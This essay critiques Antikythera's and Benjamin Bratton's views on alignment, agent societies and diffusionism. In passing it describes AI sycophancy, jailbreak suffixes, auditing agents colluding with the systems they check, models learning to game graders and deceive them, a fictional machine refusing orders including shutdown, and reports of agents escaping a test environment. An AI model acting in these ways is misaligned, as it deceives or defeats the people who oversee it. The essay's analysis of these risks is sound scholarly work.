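Bratton concedes part of this. In "After Alignment" he distinguished lower-case alignment, a useful tactic for making AI do what someone intends, from upper-case Alignment, a doctrine about how machine intelligence should develop in the long run. According to Antikythera's transcript, he also admitted that his sketch of the field matched its "popular and populist guise" better than the serious research. In 2024 he said of getting an AI to do what you ask, "In the short term, yeah, it's fine."

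The trouble with this reply is that alignment researchers worry most about the long term. A system with a slightly wrong goal can do more damage as it becomes more capable and harder to correct. Bratton's own hopes depend on solving that problem, because people can't steer AI toward a viable planet if it doesn't do what they intend.

His complaint applies better to some of the ways companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that five leading AI assistants tended to go along with users' stated opinions, and that raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Bratton's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* describes the result well as "an obsequious mirror version of its user." But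 alignment researchers call this sycophancy and treat it as a failure of alignment.

For the third premise, Bratton points to a similarity between language models, which repeatedly predict what comes next, and brains, which also seem to predict constantly. There is some evidence for this. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast, and reported in 2022 that the patients' brains, like a language model, were predicting the next word. But Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth found that models trained for other tasks, such as translation, can match brain data about as well as language models do. The match may instead come from generally useful features of language, which would make it weak evidence that the brain is predicting.

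AI has given neuroscientists a good hypothesis and a new tool. But this gives little support to Bratton's conclusion, since neuroscientists can learn just as much from a model that does exactly what they ask. The four steps show that human self-image is a poor standard for designing AI, but not that anyone should want AI to be less aligned in the researchers' sense.

### Reflectionism

Bratton opposes an attitude he calls reflectionism. In 2023 he defined it loosely as the belief that AI does or should resemble people. In the MIT lecture the next year he called it "doublethink," according to Antikythera's transcript, because it holds both that AI isn't like us and must become more like us, and that the problem with AI is that it only mirrors us, including our biases and economic injustices. He said the same person sometimes expresses both views in one sentence, but he didn't name anyone who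 had.

The two halves contradict each other in their extreme forms, because AI cannot be both entirely unlike us and entirely human. More careful versions are compatible. A language model can pick up stereotypes from human writing and also fail in ways no person would. In 2023, for example, Andy Zou and colleagues found that adding a string of near-gibberish to a harmful request could get chatbots to comply. It is therefore consistent to want both fewer stereotypes and fewer strange failures.

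The mirror metaphor also allows for more difference between AI and humans than Bratton suggests. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, uses it in *Inaugural Lecture* to explain what AI tools are and are not. In her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), she argues that these systems reflect patterns in recorded human behavior without having minds of their own. A reflection looks like a person but lacks almost everything else about one, so calling AI a mirror can emphasize how unlike us it is.

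Bratton himself says the two halves mostly belong to different groups. People in AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias, tend to stress the mirror, while people worried about catastrophic risk tend to stress the difference. Their disagreement is normal, and both groups could be partly right. Bratton keeps a version of the mirror too, since he hopes AI will show people what they are "but cannot see and cannot feel."

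### Less alignment, better outcomes

In the 2024 lectures, Bratton put his position on a chart with two dimensions, more or less alignment and good or bad outcomes.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **More alignment** | The usual hope | "Alignment overfitting": AI locks in today's values |
| **Less alignment** | The neglected case | The usual fear |

"Overfitting" is a machine-learning term for a model that fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Bratton fears that people will freeze their current values into AI, which he calls an existential risk. If people in 1800 had built powerful AI and aligned it with their governments' values, it might have protected slavery. Some people who worry about AI risk share this fear, including the philosopher William MacAskill, who calls it value lock-in and discusses it at length in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

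Bratton is most interested in cases where less alignment has a good outcome. The program calls this "productive disalignment," and Antikythera's report on the London studio describes it as letting AI think in ways "intentionally distinct from human norms." Bratton presented the idea as a starting point and gave no clear real-world example in the lectures.

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go. Experts first thought its Move 37 in the second game was a mistake, then recognized how good it was. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo on human games. A year later the company trained AlphaGo Zero without any, and it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021 and found that human play became better and more original after AlphaGo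 appeared.

This is a strong case for AI that doesn't resemble people, but both programs did what DeepMind wanted, which was to win at Go, so they were fully aligned in the researchers' sense. *Traversing the Uncanny Ridge*, a studio project about image generators that produce dull, overfamiliar pictures, also fits that sense of alignment. It proposes a mathematical measure of novelty, tailored to each user, that developers could train models to increase. A model that learns to surprise a user who wants to be surprised becomes better aligned with that user.

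Research on computer vision gives the chart more direct support. In 2023, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths compared 491 vision models by how closely their internal representations of images matched human ones. The most and least humanlike models both learned new categories from a few examples better than those in the middle. The humanlike models also did better on misleading and unfamiliar images. So resemblance helped but wasn't the only way to do well, at least on these tasks.

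Real disobedience is easier to find in fiction. In Stanislaw Lem's story "Golem XIV," which Bratton and Agüera y Arcas discuss with approval, a military supercomputer refuses to work on war and turns to philosophy. Less alignment would lead to a good outcome here, at least for the people its owners meant to attack. But the owners couldn't have known in advance which orders it would refuse. A machine that could reject a war could also reject a request to shut down, and the chart doesn't show how to get the first kind of refusal without the second.

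### Bidirectional alignment

Bratton proposes bidirectional alignment, in which AI adapts to society and society adapts to AI. In "After Alignment" he summed it up as "AI aligning to culture's wisdom, culture to AI's disclosures." He models this on climate science, in which simulations revealed something about the world that gave societies a reason to change.

In 2024 Hua Shen and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers and proposed a framework that they also called bidirectional alignment. It combines the usual goal of aligning AI with people and the goal of helping people and societies adjust to AI. *Human–AI Coevolution*, by Li, Yu and colleagues including Shen, sorts 218 works by how much people delegate to AI and argues that human development should be a goal in its own right. It emphasizes practical skills, such as thinking critically about an AI's answers. Bratton has a larger change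 in mind, in which people revise their picture of what they are.

Three of the program's studio projects explore the human side of this exchange.

William Morgan, Sarah Olimpia Scott and Daniel Barcay began HAIID, the 2023 studio's project on human–AI interaction design. It catalogs hundreds of ways people relate to AI or imagine they do, including odd beliefs about what AI is and wants. Older software relied on spatial ideas such as folders and windows, while chatbots rely on social cues, so designers increasingly create personalities instead of paths through menus. Bratton adds that an AI that knows someone well may produce an "inverse uncanny valley," in which a person is disturbed to see herself as the machine does. The catalog could help designers notice possibilities they would have missed, but it can't show how common each pattern is or which ones do harm.

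*Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Tomei, 2025) describes a theory of how people and AI respond to each other's strategies. The paper calls the theory a thought experiment and divides the process into three steps: a mutation, an adaptation to it and a counteradaptation to that. For example, certain wasps lay eggs in caterpillars, the caterpillars evolve an immune response, and the wasps evolve a venom that shuts it down.

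They apply the steps to Go. AlphaGo's Move 37 is the mutation, and Lee's equally surprising Move 78, which won him the fourth game, is the adaptation. The counteradaptation came years later, when amateurs learned from an AI how to beat programs of AlphaGo's strength. This last step is based on research by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, who trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games. A strong amateur learned the program's method well enough to win without a computer's help. But this research wasn't a response to Lee's move, so the three events don't really form a chain of adaptations.

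The idea is more convincing for security. In one scenario, governments require AI companies to watermark generated images, and hackers learn to erase the watermarks and forge them on real photographs. Frisch and colleagues conclude that fixed guardrails may be futile against opponents who keep adapting. They compare this to the contest between chatbot developers and users who write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety rules. Security researchers have long known this about their field, but it is a useful warning to anyone who expects to solve alignment permanently.

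The third project, Loewith's *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution* (2025), is about how well people and AI can predict each other. Loewith suggests that people have usually understood the animals, plants and tools around them better than these could "predict" people, and that AI may reverse this. She classifies prediction by degree, from following simple rules to a speculative ability to read minds. She then maps past, present and imagined relationships, with the degree of human prediction of AI on one axis and of AI prediction of humans on the other. Her abstract describes no measurements.

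Researchers could measure at least part of this. Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in psychology experiments. They reported in 2025 that it predicted new participants' choices better than specialized psychological models in nearly every experiment. With a matching test of how well people predict AI systems, researchers could plot a measured point on Loewith's map. The test would also help with safety, since people can supervise a system more easily if they can tell what it will do.

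None of the three projects explains how to tell a good adaptation from a bad one, which is the most obvious question about bidirectional alignment. Societies adapt to AI all the time. The abstract of *Human-AI Coevolution (Abstract Reprint)* describes a loop in which people's choices train recommendation systems that then shape their later choices, often with "unintended" results. Few people would call it progress when a newspaper adapts to AI by rewriting its headlines to rank higher in an algorithm.

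Bratton's answer, as far as he has one, is that culture should align with what AI discloses about reality. That would rule out the headlines. But people would first have to know that the disclosure was true, which is one of the seven problems listed in *The Model Is The Message*. An AI may find a pattern that no one can test, and people would then have to accept it as an insight or dismiss it as noise. Even a well-established fact doesn't determine what to do. Climate models can show that emissions cause warming, but voters still have to decide who should cut them and who should pay.

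### Five stages of grief

In "The Five Stages of AI Grief," a 2024 essay in Noema, Bratton turned from alignment to the whole public debate about AI. He regards AI as another "Copernican trauma" and sorts Western reactions to it by Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stages of grief:

- Denial: AI isn't real or intelligent, only statistics.
- Anger: AI is a threat and a symbol of power, and people must resist it.
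- Bargaining: ethics, laws and alignment with human values will keep AI under control.
- Depression: catastrophe is probable or even certain.
- Acceptance: machine intelligence was an inevitable result of evolution, so nobody is responsible for it.

Bratton endorses none of these and calls his own position "Non-Grief." He holds that today's AI is certainly not the AI to come, and that human intelligence was never quite what people thought it was. In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, a short response on his website, Stephen Downes (2024) agreed completely that AI upsets old ideas about the mind, but preferred to call this a revolution instead of a trauma.

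A more serious objection is that the essay diagnoses opponents instead of answering them. Bratton anticipates this and writes that his scheme "is not a psychological diagnosis; it is mere typology." He also says that each stage contains some truth. But he introduces each one with a list of "symptomatic statements," and finds "neurosis and self-deception" in all of them. He describes how Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, moves from one failed prediction to the next, but doesn't address Marcus's technical arguments. The scheme also makes disagreement difficult, because it treats everyone who takes another view as grieving.

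The essay's best arguments are about denial. In the earlier London lecture, Bratton pointed out that calling AI "just statistics" is like calling food "just molecules", and in the essay he adds that people who say AI can't write a great opera usually can't write one either. He is less persuasive about bargaining. He argues that treaties worked for nuclear weapons because governments understood their destructive effects, whereas nobody knows what AI will do or even what it is, so any policy will have unintended consequences. But leaving AI alone would have unintended consequences too, and regulators often deal with things they don't fully understand. Doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without knowing how it worked, and they made it safer by watching what happened to patients.

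His account of depression also leaves out most of the people who worry about AI catastrophe. He complains that researchers once studied it as an unlikely event and that popular discussion came to treat it as inevitable. But when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5 or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Those odds are far from certainty, but they are high enough that grief isn't needed to explain why people work on alignment.

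## Societies of AI agents, institutional alignment and diffusionism

Antikythera considers such a catastrophe unlikely. It expects advanced AI to be a society in which vast numbers of agents work among people and keep one another in check, much as courts and regulators do. It also wants AI to spread quickly, so that people learn to live with it by using it.

### The case against a single superintelligence

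Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) published *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* in *Science* in March. James Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and all three authors work with Google. They reject the "singularity," the idea that one machine will keep improving itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. They call this idea "almost certainly wrong" and begin their case with history.

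In their account, past leaps in intelligence came when individuals formed larger groups. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate beyond any member's lifetime. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding the economy they served.

This history is only partly right. Language and writing clearly made groups more capable, but the human brain also roughly tripled in size over about three million years, which was an upgrade to the individual. The primate evidence is disputed too. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

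Evans and colleagues say that reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, already produce debates among several points of view. They conclude that the next leap will come from many interacting minds, human and artificial. They say people and AI systems will combine in "centaurs," a chess term for a human and a computer playing as a team. One person might direct a hundred agents, or one agent might serve a whole department. Policies designed around a single superintelligence would then be aimed at "preventing a technology that may never exist."

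### What the reasoning study found

The claim about internal debates comes from Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, whose co-authors include Evans and Agüera y Arcas. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, math, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models, including one built on the same base model as each reasoning model. They then used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count signs of conversation in the written reasoning, such as questions with answers, changes of viewpoint and disagreements.

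DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to include questions and answers to them, and 21 points more likely to include a change of viewpoint, even after the researchers controlled for length. The differences for QwQ-32B were 46 and 38 points. Gemini also divided the reasoning into separate "voices," and identified seven when DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite one sentence, including one that proposed wordings and another that objected when those wordings added new ideas.

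To check this method, the team gave Gemini transcripts of real debates without the speakers' names. It assigned the words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. But those debates had several speakers, and Gemini may also find several voices in one model's reasoning where a reader would see a single person considering objections.

The team also intervened directly in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a feature that is active when text expresses surprise, as with "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, while weakening the feature lowered it to 23.8%. However, strengthening a random conversational feature helped only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the gain came from surprise in particular. Surprise may simply make the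 model stop and reconsider, but the team's statistical analysis attributes less than a quarter of the effect to checking, backtracking and similar habits. Something else may therefore be involved, though not necessarily a society.

In a final set of experiments, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct, properly formatted answers. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it also began to question and contradict itself more often. Models first trained on sample dialogues learned faster than those first trained on monologues, reaching 38% accuracy instead of 28% after 40 steps. A Qwen model without either kind of prior training eventually caught up. With a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the dialogue-trained version was still well ahead after 150 steps, with 40% accuracy compared with 18% for the monologue-trained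 version.

These experiments are good evidence that arguing back and forth helps small models with this kind of puzzle, and that training can elicit this behavior. Evans and colleagues claim more when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of models like DeepSeek-R1. The causal tests used much smaller models, and the evidence for full-size ones is correlational. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a debate among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a debate. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark goes much further in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He takes such findings to mean that language models "are becoming alive," in the sense that they must simulate a world and other minds to solve hard problems.

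Even a much stronger result would not show that the next leap will be social, because all these voices come from one model. If a single model can get the benefits of debate by itself, that is also a reason to expect the leap to come from a single very capable system. Google DeepMind researchers keep both possibilities open. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination among agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new technical paradigms and AI that improves itself.

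### Institutional alignment

If AI takes the form of a society, its institutions will matter as much as its individual agents. Evans and colleagues compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to a parent correcting a child. They argue that this method cannot scale to billions of agents because it involves two parties at a time.

The comparison with parenting describes the problem slightly wrongly, because a company trains a model once and every agent that runs on it inherits the result. A billion agents therefore don't need separate training, but people cannot rate everything those agents go on to do with one another. Two agents that behave well in separate chats could still start a price war, or each wait indefinitely for the other's approval.

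Evans and colleagues propose institutional alignment, which means governing agents through roles, rules and mutual checks. A courtroom works because "judge," "attorney" and "jury" are defined positions that different people can fill. Bratton develops the idea in the research brief for Agentworld, Antikythera's unit on societies of agents. He thinks markets will coordinate much of what agents do but cannot settle other questions a society has to decide, such as who is guilty or who is sick. He also wants institutions to use conflict, since cross-examination and peer review improve claims by challenging them. Each institution could then use the reliable outputs of others, as a court relies on a laboratory's report.

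Bratton argues that a good institution gives reliable results "regardless of which qualified actor occupies a given role." But ensuring that the actors are qualified is much of the difficulty. Courts work partly because governments select judges with some care and remove corrupt ones, and no set of rules would save a court in which everyone meant to deceive. Evans and colleagues also want government AI systems with "explicitly invested values" such as due process. Developers would have to get those values into the models, which is the ordinary alignment problem. Institutions can therefore supplement the training of individual models but cannot replace it.

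Interchangeable roles also make it harder to know whom to blame. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, accepts that people or machines might fill a role equally well, but argues that a named person must still answer for the whole system. Neely, who advises on AI governance, suggests that leaders ask whether they can name the one executive who owns the system, and also ask who would find out first if it changed its own configuration.

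### Auditing a hiring algorithm

Evans and colleagues give the example of a labor department's AI that audits a company's hiring algorithm for disparate impact. In law, a rule has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

Suppose the algorithm screens 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and passes 1,000 of the men and 700 of the women. The women's pass rate of 14% is 70% of the men's rate of 20%. Under a long-standing US agency guideline, a ratio below 80% suggests a problem, so the auditor looks further. It resubmits the same applications, changing one detail at a time, and finds that the algorithm marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment. The company's system replies that such gaps predict poor performance, and the auditor asks for the data. A human official then decides, and the company can appeal to a court.

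Regulators could hardly do this for thousands of companies without AI of their own. Without it, Evans and colleagues imagine, financial regulators would be sending business school graduates with spreadsheets to fight collusion among AI-assisted trading platforms.

Now suppose both systems run on the same underlying model, which treats a gap in employment as a sign of an unreliable worker. The auditor would still find the difference in pass rates, since that takes only arithmetic. But it would find the company's explanation convincing and might clear the algorithm. If each system misses a certain kind of bias 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 1% of the time. If their errors are identical, both will miss it 10% of the time, so the audit adds nothing.

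Real models fall between these extremes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Antikythera warns that agents with too much in common have the stability of a monoculture, which comes just before "correlated failure." It recommends agents that follow the same procedures but have different models of the world. The labor department could buy its auditor from another developer, but this would help less than it seems to, because a few companies make the leading models and train them on much of the same text.

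The two systems could also collude without anyone planning it. If the department rewards its auditor for closing cases quickly, and the company rewards its system for passing audits, the company's system may learn to produce a certain kind of report and the auditor may learn to approve it. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed a similar effect in a simulated market, where simple pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Officials could guard against this by planting applications with a known bias and having people recheck a random sample of audits.

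Evans and colleagues write that "humans remain in the loop." In the brief, Bratton is less confident and says that agents may work too fast for people to supervise individual decisions. He suggests "institutions about institutions," but an AI system that audits other AI auditors could share their flaws or collude with them. At some point the chain of audits has to include a person or a test that doesn't depend on the same models.

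The audit also depends on politics. In April 2025 President Donald Trump directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and an auditor built to follow that instruction might never compare the pass rates. Halpern, in *A Government of Agents*, describes AI platforms in fields from climate science to military operations that treat politics as "a matter of automated bureaucracy." Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi share the program's dislike of the singularity but doubt that AI can take over this work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they call it a scandal that the singularity still shapes debate, and they see no promise of "truly post-human bureaucracy."

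### A trillion minds

The Agentworld brief imagines 8 billion people living beside 800 billion to a trillion human-level AI minds. Bratton compares this to a change around 1900, when machines began to do most of the physical labor in Western Europe and the United States. He thinks AI is now overtaking people in mental labor. People would remain "normatively central but computationally secondary," meaning they would still set society's values while machines did most of its thinking.

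Bratton describes an agent as an assembly that includes a trained model, a persona, a memory, a set of skills and permissions, and a "harness," the software that connects the model to tools and other agents. Users see one consistent character because they expect to. In Antikythera's *What is Agentworld?*, an extract from the brief, Bratton calls the human form a mask that helps agents fit into a world made for people. He also thinks the harness often matters more than the model, so an ordinary model with a rich harness can achieve more than a stronger model alone.

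This account makes the population figures hard to interpret, because an agent that can split into a thousand copies for a minute and then merge them again could count as one mind or a thousand. Eight hundred billion agents is also a very large number for today's hardware, about 50,000 for each of the 15 million H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate. If computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, that would fall to about 40 in six years, so the scenario is conceivable within a decade, especially if most agents are idle most of the time.

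In September 2026 Bratton presented much the same picture on a more prominent platform, Google DeepMind's new institute for essays on AI. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental tasks, may first appear in a society of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. Neely quotes them as writing that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude" and that the intelligence of these networks will lie in their rules, procedures and precedents. Both points had already appeared in the brief. The link to AGI is the more useful addition, because it suggests that testing models one at a time could miss when a group of them becomes capable of something new.

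### Diffusionism

Antikythera's policy for this future is diffusionism. In announcing its venture Diffusion, Antikythera predicts that making general machine intelligence cheap and widespread will be "on net, extremely positive, but also bumpy as hell."

The main problem Antikythera sees is an "alignment gap," in which the abilities of the best models grow faster than societies can absorb them. The gap widens with every release, making bidirectional alignment, the mutual adaptation of AI and society, harder to achieve. Antikythera wants to narrow the gap by speeding up society's adaptation rather than slowing AI down, with people finding new uses for AI and institutions changing as a result.

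Antikythera also wants to balance the usual talk of "red lines," things that AI must never do, with "green lines." These are conditions that keep the widest range of possibilities open to as many people as possible. Antikythera gives no examples, but a right to move an agent's memory from one company to another might qualify. It accepts that some red lines may also be necessary.

In the brief, Bratton writes that "deep and rapid diffusion" serves alignment better than coordination from above, and that alignment results from contact between AI and society and nobody can impose it in advance. He expects law, medicine and education to adapt at very different speeds. In a table of old and new attitudes, he replaces "Prevent problems by premodeling them" with "Find problems by encountering them."

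This is sensible for many uses. A school that tries AI tutors for a term will probably learn more about them than a ministry that writes rules beforehand, and it can stop if the pupils learn less. But experiment is a bad way to find out whether a model helps people make a dangerous virus, because one failure could kill millions.

Diffusionism also conflicts with the program's plans for institutions. A labor department can audit a private hiring algorithm only if a mandate from above, in the form of a law, compels the company to open it to inspection. Bratton writes that complex societies need structure "beyond spontaneous order." He could say that governments should set up the checks and let people experiment with how to use AI, but this would require more planning than the brief's slogans suggest.

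### Why doom might not be low

Bratton's brief gives one page to the slogan "P(weird) = high" and "P(doom) = low." P(doom) is AI researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Bratton gives no number or argument for the low P(doom), but the rest of the brief suggests a case for it. A single mind that outgrows all others has no precedent in evolution, which produced higher intelligence by joining separate things. Energy and the difficulty of coordination would limit AI's growth, and rival agents would restrain one another.

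The lack of a precedent is weak evidence, because evolution never produced a mind that could copy itself in seconds either. Limits on growth could also lie far above human ability. Antikythera often contrasts "symbiogenesis," the merging of organisms into new forms of life, with Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. But the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* shows that researchers are still asking whether the biological comparison is useful at all. Most of the case also concerns a single superintelligence, and a catastrophe may not require one.

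Lewis Hammond and colleagues describe three ways that groups of AI agents can go wrong in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can fight, and agents can cooperate in ways that harm people. The "flash crash" of May 2010 shows how such failures might happen. Automated trading programs helped drive the Dow Jones index down by nearly 1,000 points before it recovered most of the loss within the hour. No program was in charge, and none was meant to cause a crash. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterward, but nobody could undo the damage from a war between automated weapons. Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, raised the question of whether groups of agents could have unforeseen abilities, after reports that AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken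 into another company's site.

Bratton replies that institutions can manage conflict and put it to use. He also admits that agents may fail together if they are too similar and may be unable to cooperate if they are too different, and he calls the safe range between these extremes a "narrow corridor." If the corridor is narrow, it is hard to see why the chance of missing it should be low.

People could also lose control without any crash or war. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces them in these roles, that incentive weakens, and a state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Agentworld's "computationally secondary" humans are in this position. Bratton expects them to concentrate on values, oversight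 and long-term judgment, then adds, "Or, something else?" He doesn't explain what would keep them influential.

Diffusionism is a partial answer, since people with cheap AI of their own may keep some bargaining power. But this works only while a person and an AI together are worth more than the AI alone. In chess, where the term "centaur" for human-AI teams comes from, human help improved computer play for some years and then stopped adding much.

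Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, warned in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," Forbes Australia reported. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is one expert's forecast, but it includes a mechanism, unlike Bratton's slogan. The program could reply with Evans and colleagues' principle that "power must check power." That would help if only some agents were untrustworthy, but not if the same kind of training had taught nearly all of them, including the auditing agents, to deceive their graders.

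The Diffusion announcement describes the consequences of error as "astronomical, perhaps existential." Antikythera means the danger that societies commit early to bad technological paths, not an AI takeover. But if early mistakes can be that hard to reverse, societies cannot safely wait to find all of them by experiment.
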